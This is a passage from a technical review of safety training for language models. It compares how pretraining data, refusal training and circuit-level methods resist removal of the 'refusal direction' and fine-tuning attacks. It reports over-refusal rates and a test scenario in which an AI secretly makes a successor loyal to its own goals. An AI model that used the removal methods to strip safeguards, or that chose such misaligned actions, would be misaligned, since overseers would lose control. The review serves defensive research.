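- **Scores 4 and 5.** A language model turned the document into a dialogue in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and gives reasons. It then rewrote such dialogues as educational articles, which the researchers call moral education data.

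The last component is a harmfulness tag, a special token that the researchers inserted at random positions in harmful text, with the tags amounting to 5% of the text's length. Because safe text never contains the tag, the probability the model assigns to it serves as a running estimate of how harmful the text is.

Safe Beam Search uses this estimate while the model writes. At each step it discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to be followed by the tag and keeps the most probable of the rest. Suppose four continuations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the chances that the tag comes next are 30%, 2%, 25% and 1%, respectively. The search drops the first and third and ranks the second highest, although the first was the most probable.

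### What each ingredient added

All the models then had the same kind of instruction tuning, which included refusals, and they looked about equally safe. The differences appeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, which have nothing to do with safety:

| Pretraining data | Attack success after arithmetic fine-tuning | Average on nine general tests |
|---|---|---|
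| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Score 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Also refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not listed separately |
| Also moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Also harmfulness tags | about 8% | not listed separately |

Training on safe text alone made the model less safe than training on all the text. Maini and colleagues explain that a model trained without unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The difference was small, at five points, but Sam and colleagues, who used the same data sources, also found that safe text alone produced the least safe base models.

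In Maini and colleagues' experiments, rewritten text lowered attack success by 10.2 points, refusal dialogues by 8.5, and moral education by 5.1. Their claim that moral education brought the largest gain is inconsistent with these figures. They tested each ingredient only on top of the earlier ones, so a different order might have given different gains.

General test scores hardly changed, but accuracy on GSM8K was between 4.7% and 7.7% for all the models, too low to reveal much damage to mathematical ability.

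The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. But Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal of 33.2% for the released model, SafeLM, and 13.6% to 17.2% for their own models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, over-refusal fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Much of the over-refusal therefore seems to come from SafeLM's post-training.

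### Removing a direction from the same models

Because Maini and colleagues released a model for most steps of the recipe, Agnihotri and colleagues could test which steps make refusal harder to remove. They gave six of these models 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, with and without direction removal.

Before the direction was removed, the model trained with rewritten text but no tags or refusal dialogues refused harmful prompts most often. Afterward, it answered many of them. The models trained on unfiltered text and on safe text alone also refused fewer harmful prompts after the removal. Adding either tags or refusal dialogues to the rewritten text made this drop smaller, and the model trained with the full recipe had the smallest drop. All the models rarely refused harmless prompts, before or after the removal. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of data spreads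 safety across the model's representations.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. With 50 harmful prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The study also didn't directly test its claim that "refusal-only" training is fragile, because none of the six models had refusal dialogues as its only safety ingredient.

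The way the researchers estimated the direction is a bigger problem. They subtracted each group's own average from its activations, pooled the harmful and harmless groups, and took the direction of greatest variation. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between the groups, which is what a difference-in-means direction measures. Only variation within the groups remains, and in some models it may have little to do with refusal. Qwen3 lost no refusals in this test, although other researchers had removed refusal from earlier Qwen models with a single direction. The full recipe may have made refusal robust, or the test may have removed the wrong direction.

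### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* has a narrower aim. O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that lack knowledge related to biological weapons, whether or not the models refuse to discuss the subject. They pretrained each model on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter first lets through every document with fewer than two terms from a list, which is more than 90% of the data, and flags the rest. One version removes all the flagged documents. A milder version, used in the last part of pretraining, runs a classifier on them and keeps those it labels harmless. The classifier stage used less than 1% as much computation as training.

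The table compares the unfiltered model with the one that had the milder filter in the last stage:

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, questions that are hard to guess | 43.6% | 33.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 51.9% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.2% | 55.8% |

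The filtered model still scored somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing on the biology questions. But when the researchers scored each answer separately, without showing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The researchers then trained the models on text about the subject that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still not much training in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and the researchers think good data would be harder to obtain.

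They also added documents with deliberately wrong biology to replace the missing knowledge. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised scores on the biology tests. Combining filtering with rerouting was more useful because it improved resistance to prompts that contain worked examples and to attacks on the activations.

### Missing knowledge and a disposition to refuse

Filtering out harmful text made a model less safe in one study but gave unusually durable protection in the other. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of what the filter removes. Some harmful behavior requires precise facts that come from a small share of the training documents, while other behavior, such as writing insults or trying to comply with a harmful request, requires only a general manner of responding that a model can learn from almost any text.

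Suppose a model was never trained on the rules of some card game and also refuses to discuss card games. Further training can remove the refusal, but the model still can't explain the rules until someone supplies them, either in the prompt or in a great deal of new training text. If a model has learned the rules but refuses to give them, direction removal can be enough to get an answer, because the rules are still stored in the model.

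Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data doesn't teach the model to decline, so the model may try to help and get the facts wrong. It also offers no protection when the user supplies the facts, as the earlier tests with passages in the prompt showed. And it suits only harms that depend on rare information, because no filter could remove everything a model needs to write, for example, a threatening letter.

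To test this explanation, O'Brien and colleagues took two chat models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on unfiltered data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They measured compliance with 250 harmful requests under several attacks. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Rerouting protected both models better. These results fit the explanation, but they aren't direct evidence against the full safety pretraining recipe, because the description of the filtered model mentions only filtering, not the refusal dialogues, moral education or tags.

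Developers can also take a middle course between removing knowledge and teaching refusal. In July 2026, Anthropic described a pretraining method that confines dual-use knowledge to particular modules, which the developer can leave on for the full model or switch off for a version without that knowledge.

### Pretraining on text about AI behavior

If filtering pretraining data does little to change a model's dispositions, adding text might do more. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether a model behaves like the AI systems described in its training data. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI that deceives people or seeks power, and a model trained to answer as an AI assistant might imitate that behavior.

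They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights. One had ordinary web text and one had most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations. The test gave each model a scenario with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one, for example secretly making a successor loyal to its own goals:

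| Pretraining data | Questions used to write the synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column of results matters more because it covers questions without matching documents. The training data included thousands of documents generated for each question in the first set, so a model could do well there by repeating what it had read. In the second column, the good examples helped just as much, but the bad examples had no effect. The evidence that stories about dangerous AI make models dangerous is therefore weaker than the evidence that good examples help.

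As in *Safety Pretraining*, adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. The added documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it.

Unlike the refusal tests in earlier sections, this test measures which of two described actions a small model selects. It does not measure how the model responds to requests for harmful information, or what a capable system would do. With the added documents, average performance on seven general tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs, so some of that drop may be chance.

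### Do the effects survive post-training?

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Perhaps post-training can suppress misbehavior more easily when a model has learned to represent it clearly. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning.

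Later studies had conflicting results on whether the effects of such training last. OpenAI's March 2026 follow-up, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, found that the effects tend to disappear during reasoning training and bring no clear improvement in more realistic tests, according to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). That paper also cites a more favorable result from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Training on documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of the values it should have, improved behavior in new situations, and the improvement could last through reinforcement learning.

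Another study from Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about a model's specification before fine-tuning them on examples of good behavior. This worked better than fine-tuning alone at every fine-tuning dataset size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

Baines and colleagues show that later data can easily override such documents. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships, and trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens describing dispatchers who follow a fair-allocation charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

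Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored saving money lowered this to 13%. The model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so its stated values did not reliably predict its choices. The opposite test produced a smaller but still large change. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time, which fell to 46% when 2% of the examples favored the charter.

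The effect of the charter documents also depended on the fine-tuning method. In a separate experiment with a Gemma model, they raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The setting is artificial and the researchers ran most conditions only once, but a drop from 90% to 13% is hard to attribute to chance.

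The charter documents did help with rules that fine-tuning left out. When GLM-4.5-Air was fine-tuned on examples covering five of the charter's seven rules, it followed the other two 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. Much of this benefit came from the documents' examples of the rules in use, because it shrank when the researchers replaced the examples for those two rules with general descriptions.

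### Early training, or more and better data?

A model trained on safety data from the start is usually also trained on more of it, and often on more kinds. A fair test of early safety training therefore has to keep the data the same and vary only its timing.

Minder and colleagues had a language model insert a short first-person comment into about 10% of the documents in a pretraining set, using a written constitution to judge the text. They then trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining and another only in the final stage. Both trained on the same comments and documents, but the late model also processed the documents again as context for the comments. Both models had the same post-training.

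Adding the comments early was better for teaching values than adding them at the end. The early model scored 19 points higher than the late one on avoiding risky choices in moral dilemmas, and 14 points higher on hard questions about the constitution. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantages were about 4 and 7 points, so small experiments may underestimate the benefit of starting early. But the late model resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the early one.

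Direction removal also affected values and refusal differently. It largely erased jailbreak resistance in all the models, and those trained with comments lost the most. This result is less encouraging than that of Agnihotri and colleagues, although the two teams used different pretraining recipes and different estimates of the direction. The early models' scores on the constitution and the dilemmas fell, but they kept their lead. Further training on chemistry had a similar effect. The success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Early comments gave no clear protection against this, but the early models kept their lead on values. Mixing in 5% safety data restored the refusals.

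These values may be less firmly established than the scores suggest. Minder and colleagues measured them by the probabilities the models assigned to multiple-choice options, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they write freely. In addition, the advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers were written in the same voice as the comments.

More safety data does not reliably make a model safer either. Sam and colleagues varied the point in pretraining at which safety data was introduced. After fine-tuning on arithmetic, the model that was safest under ordinary sampling had received safety data from 20% of the way through pretraining. With Safe Beam Search, introducing the data at the beginning worked best, perhaps because the model needs long training to predict the harmfulness tag accurately. Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from a tenth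 of the synthetic data. After post-training, their models chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time when the good examples had appeared throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they had appeared only in the last 1%.

One result with harmfulness tags seems to favor early training. Maini and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning on arithmetic, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against a model that had the tags in its pretraining data, and about 30% of the time against one that had them only in instruction tuning. But the first model was also trained on far more tagged text, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

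The content of the data matters. In small models, Minder and colleagues replaced the first-person comments with third-person ones or with plain summaries, and most of the improvement in following the constitution disappeared. Commenting on only harmful or only harmless documents also weakened the models' values and resistance to jailbreaks. These results fit the gains Maini and colleagues saw as they added new kinds of text, but neither team varied the number of kinds while holding the total amount of safety data constant.

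## Whether refusal remains a single direction after each method

Arditi and colleagues stopped ordinary chat models from refusing by removing one direction. Later studies found many refusal directions in similar models. Both findings can be true because a model can have many refusal directions and still stop refusing when it loses any one of them. Researchers therefore have to remove directions from a trained model to learn what the training method changed. In such tests, one direction still controlled most refusals after recovery training and latent adversarial training. It usually controlled far fewer after DeepRefusal, and the share after rerouting fell between the two.

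### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues extended their gradient search from single directions to whole regions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction that can be made by adding non-negative amounts of a few basis vectors b, which are at right angles to each other:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

The search looks for basis vectors such that every direction in the cone passes both the adding and the removing test.

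A toy example shows how one model can have infinitely many such directions. Suppose a harmful request has the activation (3, 3), and the model refuses when the two numbers add up to more than 4.

| Direction removed | Remaining activation | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 3) | 6 | refuses |
| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | complies |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.36, 0.48) | 0.12 | complies |
| (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 | complies |
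| (0.8, −0.6) | (2.52, 3.36) | 5.88 | refuses |

Removing any direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves a sum of at most 3, so the model complies. Adding any of these directions raises the sum, so they all also pass the addition test. Yet the model has only one mechanism, which checks one sum. The last direction in the table lies outside the cone, and removing it changes almost nothing.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions failed to stop refusals when removed, especially in smaller models. This may be partly because, as in the toy example, removing one of two equal signals leaves half of the sum that produces a refusal, while removing one of five leaves four-fifths.

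The size of a cone therefore does not show how many mechanisms a model has. The representationally independent directions described earlier are better evidence of several mechanisms. But the researchers optimized all their directions on the same target responses, which they acknowledge may have limited the search to similar mechanisms.

### Different directions for different refusals

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, requests that leave out essential information and questions that treat the model as a person.

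In Gemma, repeated estimates for the same category had average cosine similarities above 0.97. Similarities between categories ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, so the differences are much too large to be sampling noise. Safety categories tended to be more similar to each other than to the rest.

Adding any of the directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often, with a similar trade-off between the two. For example, when the researchers added each of four directions separately, strongly enough for Gemma to refuse about 65% of harmless prompts, it refused 95% to 100% of harmful ones.

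The style of refusal differed between directions. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the direction for incomplete requests replied "I can't understand what you're saying". With the direction for professional advice, it said that it was not a lawyer. This effect was clear in Gemma but weaker in Llama, where most directions produced refusals on safety grounds.

To explain the common effect, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best distinguished refused from answered prompts. Between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, depending on the layer. The researchers conclude that the categories share a core of refusal features. Some of the overlap may be an artifact, because most features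 are inactive on most prompts and the lists may include many that scored zero in every category.

The removal tests were less consistent. In Gemma, removing the direction for any single category reversed at most 14.1% of refusals, and removing the general safety direction reversed only 1.8%. But removing a direction computed from a different selection of prompts in the same safety dataset reversed 75.8%. This removal reversed 95.7% of refusals in the safety and policy categories and 25.0% of the others, which suggests that the other refusals depend on additional components.

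The paper also reports that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals across the three models. Its detailed results show that these figures come from the best of several ways of choosing prompts, and that the mixture itself averaged 35.0% to 45.8% over five random draws. The evidence for a shared core is therefore weaker than the higher figures suggest. The results also show that a model can seem to resist direction removal only because the researchers estimated the direction poorly.

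### Removing a direction after each training method

Xie and colleagues compared direction removal across several training methods. They tested most models in two ways, removing either the direction computed from the trained model itself or the one computed from the original chat model. Each cell gives the attack success rate for the model's own direction, then for the original model's:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
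|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92.5% | 90.4% | 78.9% |
| Refusal training | 83.5 / 70.8% | 73.3 / 20.7% | 77.5 / 75.6% |
| Recovery examples | 77.7 / 76.6% | 80.6 / 16.3% | 77.4 / 76.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 91.0 / 87.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Representation rerouting | 1.2 / 48.0% | 66.0 / 7.9% | 39.5 / 27.8% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2 / 0.4% | 36.9 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 1.3% |

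Removing the original model's refusal direction from the rerouted Llama-3-8B raised attack success to 48.0%. Attack success was only 1.2% when the rerouted model's own direction was removed, which alone would make rerouting seem almost as robust as DeepRefusal. Removing a model's own direction should normally do more damage, so the 1.2% probably reflects a poor estimate of that direction. Rerouting distorts activations on harmful text, and the difference in means may have captured this distortion instead of whatever still controls refusal.

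By contrast, after Llama-2-7B was trained on recovery examples, removing the original refusal direction gave an attack success rate of only 16.3%, while removing the trained model's own direction gave 80.6%. Training had moved the refusal direction but had not made refusal much less dependent on a single direction.

The higher figure in each pair is therefore safer to rely on. By that measure, rerouting still did better than recovery examples on all three models, with rates of 39.5% to 66.0% compared with 77.4% to 80.6%. DeepRefusal did best, as expected, since it trains on direction removal, but it left Llama-2-7B substantially vulnerable.

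Resistance to prompt attacks did not reliably predict resistance to direction removal. After latent adversarial training, prefilled responses never succeeded against Llama-3-8B, and optimized text succeeded only 2.0% of the time. But removing one direction succeeded 91.0% of the time, almost the same rate as for the original model. Other teams measured lower success rates for direction removal after this kind of training, but those rates are still far above the rates for the two prompt attacks.

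Training can make a model harder to attack with prompts by strengthening its existing refusal signal. Suppose the model refuses when activation along one direction exceeds 2, and training raises this activation on harmful requests from 3 to 10. A prompt that lowers the activation by 5 used to succeed and now fails. Removing the direction sets the activation to 0, so this attack works as well as before. To resist it, the model needs another way to refuse, which DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment try to train.

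### Latent adversarial training and concentration

Abbas and colleagues found that latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations, concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2-7B, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more. They compared the original chat model with one version trained with disturbances to its input vectors and another trained with disturbances to the residual stream at the fourth layer.

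For each version, they subtracted the activations on 100 harmless instructions from those on 100 harmful ones, pair by pair. They then split the differences into components at right angles, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. If σ is a component's singular value, its share is

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The first two components accounted for about 74% of the variation after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after training on input vectors. Most of the increase over the original came from the second component, whose share rose from about 5% to 20%, while the first component's share rose only from 49% to 54%. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts thus became more concentrated, but in two directions instead of one. These shares reflect all differences between the two sets of prompts, including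 topic and wording, and not only what controls refusal.

The researchers then removed refusal directions from each version and measured how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused:

| Model | Own direction removed | Direction from the latent-trained model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2-7B chat | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Trained on input vectors | 38.1% | 13.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 16.9% | 16.9% (same direction) |

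Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training made the model more vulnerable to removal of its own refusal direction, but the difference from the original (16.9% against 20.4%) is small and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The second column of results is more informative because it shows that the direction from the latent-trained model worked better on the other two versions than their own directions did. Training on input vectors seemed to offer good protection, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used the latent-trained model's direction.

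This study used an early, untargeted form of latent adversarial training, while Xie and colleagues tested the later version that targets specific harmful answers. Neither study found that the method made refusal much less dependent on a single direction.

### Three training methods on the same base models

Most of the studies so far started from chat models that already had a refusal mechanism. Nguyen and colleagues instead started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and compared plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT), SFT with written safety reasoning, and ORPO.

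Each cell below gives three rates: attack success on WildJailbreak (2,000 disguised harmful requests), attack success on StrongREJECT, and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5 / 65.5 / 6.0% | 59.1 / 72.1 / 0.4% | 51.2 / 33.3 / 17.2% |
| SFT | 47.8 / 34.3 / 59.6% | 44.2 / 31.0 / 36.0% | 35.3 / 7.4 / 62.4% |
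| SFT with reasoning | 45.3 / 6.7 / 42.8% | 38.6 / 7.9 / 0.8% | 36.6 / 4.3 / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8 / 1.2 / 34.4% | 3.4 / 0.0 / 31.6% | 18.8 / 3.8 / 32.0% |

ORPO was the safest method in every test and also refused fewer harmless prompts than plain SFT. Adding reasoning to SFT reduced over-refusal in all three models, most of all in Gemma, but hardly improved safety on WildJailbreak in Llama and Qwen.

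The training data were not fully matched across methods, which matters most for ORPO. Only a fifth of the prompts for the two SFT methods came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, while ORPO's smaller set appears to come entirely from it. If so, a much larger share of ORPO's training data was safety data, which could explain some of its advantage. All three methods are also offline (they learn from fixed examples), and the study did not test reinforcement learning.

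In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the size of the direction relative to the model's activations peaked in the middle-to-late layers after SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models trained with reasoning compute refusal in a distinct way. Part of the difference may arise because the Gemma and Qwen versions trained with reasoning write a reasoning trace before they answer. At the end of the prompt, they are about to start reasoning, while the other versions are about to refuse or comply.

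The effect of training on refusal circuits depended heavily on the base model, and ORPO did not always spread refusal more than SFT did. In Llama, the attention head that dominated after SFT worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.33 on a scale where 1 is the whole difference between a harmful and a harmless prompt. Its effect weakened to −0.20 after training with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. The circuit after training with reasoning was also concentrated, with the largest effect coming from a single MLP (+0.90). In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly, with effects of +0.24 to +0.47 across the components tested. In Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three methods.

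Nguyen and colleagues found that replacing any one component of the even circuits in Gemma weakened refusal, so the other components did not fully make up for its loss. They call these circuits redundant, but their patching results do not establish redundancy in the sense used here.

They also did not test removing the refusal direction. A circuit spread over many components can still write its output along one direction, as the distributed neurons in Qwen2.5-7B did. It is therefore still unknown whether ORPO leaves refusal less dependent on one direction than SFT does when both start from the same base model.

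### Steering the trained models

Nguyen and colleagues added refusal directions to the activations to see whether this could make the models safer without harming their general ability. They compared layers where the refusal direction was largest with layers where patching had the strongest effect on refusal.

Steering worked better in the layers where the direction was largest. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering those layers lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 36.0% to 17.2%, while steering the other layers lowered it from 38.0% to 32.8%. In Qwen after SFT, attack success fell from 32.8% to 5.6% with steering in the layers where the direction was largest, and from 31.2% to 20.4% with steering in the others. As with fact editing, the components that patching identified as most important were not the best place to intervene.

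The side effects differed more between base models than between training methods. Gemma's accuracy on 200 MMLU questions stayed fairly stable. The SFT-trained Qwen's accuracy fell from 59.0% to 30.0% under the strongest steering, applied where the direction was largest. Llama's fell to between 0% and 4% under steering after all three training methods, so its refusal direction was closely entangled with general ability, at least when the researchers added it to the activations. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction from Llama chat models did little harm to their general abilities. Adding a large vector can push activations outside their normal range, so a collapse under steering is weaker evidence of entanglement than a collapse under removal.

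Steering could also reduce over-refusal. Steering the ORPO version of Gemma away from refusal lowered the share of XSTest prompts it refused from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. Steering a single attention head instead slightly increased over-refusal. In Llama, steering one head produced repetitive nonsense.

### The proposed trilemma

From these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose an "alignment trilemma". They want safety training to achieve three things:

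- **Distributed refusal:** refusal does not depend on a few components.
- **Separability:** making the model safer does not reduce its general ability.
- **Correctability:** developers can fix unwanted behavior with small, local edits.

None of the nine trained models had all three properties. The ORPO version of Gemma had a distributed circuit and kept its MMLU accuracy under steering, but edits to one head did not correct its over-refusal. The Gemma version trained with reasoning was easier to correct and rarely over-refused, but its circuit was uneven, and writing out the reasoning requires more compute for each answer.

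The paper observes the trilemma across nine models but does not argue that the three goals are incompatible in principle. It sets no thresholds for meeting each goal, and it counts ORPO's over-refusal as a failure of separability even though over-refusal and lost capability are different problems. The clearest conflict is between distributed refusal and correctability. If many components contribute to refusal, changing one will usually have little effect, whether the aim is to correct over-refusal or to disable safety. Developers could still correct such a model with further training or by editing many components at once, as steering Gemma's whole residual stream suggests.

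## Whether safety that resists removal must cost capability

The trilemma that Nguyen and colleagues propose suggests that developers may have to choose between safety that is hard to remove and safety that leaves general ability intact. One argument for such a conflict has three steps:

1. If safety is separable from capability, someone can remove it cheaply.
2. Safety that resists removal must therefore share components with capability, so the two are entangled.
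3. Training safety into shared components must disturb capability.

The argument uses the capability lost when safety is removed as evidence of the capability lost when it is trained in. These losses can differ, because the person removing safety and the developer adding it change the model in different ways.

### What can make safety hard to remove

Entanglement is only one possible obstacle to removal:

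| Obstacle | What removal costs | What training has to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | general ability | nothing, unless training changes how other tasks use the shared components |
| Redundancy | the effort of finding every mechanism | whatever capacity the extra mechanisms take up |
| Missing knowledge | the data and training needed to teach it | the missing subject itself |

Safety can take a lot of effort to remove even when it is separable from a model's other abilities. If a model had ten separable refusal mechanisms, removing them all would leave its other abilities intact, but someone would first have to find all ten. Leaving knowledge out of the training data can also make safety hard to remove without entangling it with other abilities. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted long fine-tuning and scored about as well as the unfiltered model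 on general tests.

Safety training can entangle refusal with a capability without weakening that capability. Suppose a model has a feature that detects chemistry and uses it to answer chemistry questions. Safety training adds a connection from this feature to refusal, which has an effect only when the request also looks harmful. The feature itself doesn't change, so the model answers harmless questions as well as before. But removing the feature to stop the refusals would also ruin the chemistry answers.

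In the same example, someone could disable refusal without reducing the model's other capabilities by cutting the new connection and leaving the feature alone. Entanglement protects safety only if the whole route from recognizing harm to refusing depends on components that other tasks need.

Fail-closed alignment shows that the capability lost through safety training and the capability lost through removing safety can also differ in real models. Training barely lowered general accuracy, but switching off neurons to disable refusal then lowered accuracy much more than it did in the original models.

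### How much room safety needs

Fail-closed alignment trained a model to refuse without ten directions. In Llama-3-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, that is a small share:

$$\frac{10}{4096} \approx 0.24\%$$

This figure does not measure the loss of capacity, because some dimensions matter more than others. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction from Gemma 2 2B, its TruthfulQA score fell noticeably, so a few important directions can matter much more than their number suggests. The model can also still use the ten directions for other requests, because fail-closed training removes them only on harmful ones. The calculation shows that there is plenty of room for several refusal mechanisms, but only capability tests can show how much they reduce capability.

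### Training only a small circuit

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers can avoid side effects by training only the part of the model that already produces refusals. The study used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which refused some harmful requests before the researchers trained them for safety. In each model, the researchers searched for a small set of MLP neurons that could produce refusals on its own while the rest of the model complied.

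Each circuit contained less than 1% of the model's parameters. With all MLP neurons outside the circuit switched off, the model refused every harmful test request. The test used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also have passed.

Separate searches on the same model found circuits that overlapped by 26%, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either circuit. If two circuits are the same size, each shares about 41% of its neurons with the other, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Removing one circuit from the models before safety training reduced refusals to almost zero. The remaining neurons could not take over, so the circuits were not redundant in the sense used here, although *SafeEvo* interprets their low overlap as redundancy. The circuits may all have depended on the neurons they shared.

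The researchers then trained the models with LoRA, but let its low-rank update BA to each weight matrix W change only the circuit:

$$W' = W + M B A$$

M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in the circuit and a 0 for every other neuron, so the weights of the other neurons stay the same. For comparison, the researchers also trained an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. These are averages over the three models:

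| Training | Attack success | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MMLU (general knowledge) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 55.6% | 64.4% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary LoRA | 6.1% | 52.3% | 63.0% | 18.3% |
| Fine-tuning, random neurons | 16.4% | 54.7% | 63.9% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning, circuit only | 5.0% | 54.9% | 64.2% | 4.7% |
| DPO, ordinary LoRA | 11.1% | 57.0% | 64.3% | 14.1% |
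| DPO, random neurons | 14.9% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 4.5% |
| DPO, circuit only | 2.7% | 54.7% | 64.5% | 8.8% |

Training only the circuit made the models safer with almost no loss of general ability. Training random neurons preserved general ability about as well, so the loss seems to have been small because the update was small. The choice of neurons did affect safety. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning comparison with four random seeds, average attack success was lower with the circuit than with random neurons in all three models.

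Over-refusal fell partly because the models refused less in general. XSTest also contains harmful prompts that resemble its harmless ones. After supervised fine-tuning, attack success on the harmful prompts averaged 53.5% for circuit training and 40.3% for ordinary LoRA. For Llama-3-8B, attack success fell only from 64.5% to 62.0%.

Small updates can reduce capability too. The same study trained Llama-3-8B with its own version of SN-Tune, which also changes only a small group of neurons. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50.3% to 31.5%, and the model refused 86.4% of harmless XSTest prompts.

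These results show that training can add safety with little loss of capability. But the researchers did not test how well the newly trained safety resists removal, so the results don't show that the same is true of safety that is hard to remove. Keeping safety in a small, known circuit might even make it easier to remove.

### Low-rank safety updates

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, compared LoRA with training all the weights. They fine-tuned three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses and no ordinary data. Each cell gives the result for the original model, then after full training, then after LoRA:

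| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on WildJailbreak | 40.1 / 0.1 / 7.8% | 18.3 / 0.1 / 0.5% | 56.7 / 0.0 / 7.2% |
| MMLU | 70.4 / 67.2 / 69.5% | 54.5 / 9.3 / 53.5% | 56.8 / 6.3 / 53.4% |
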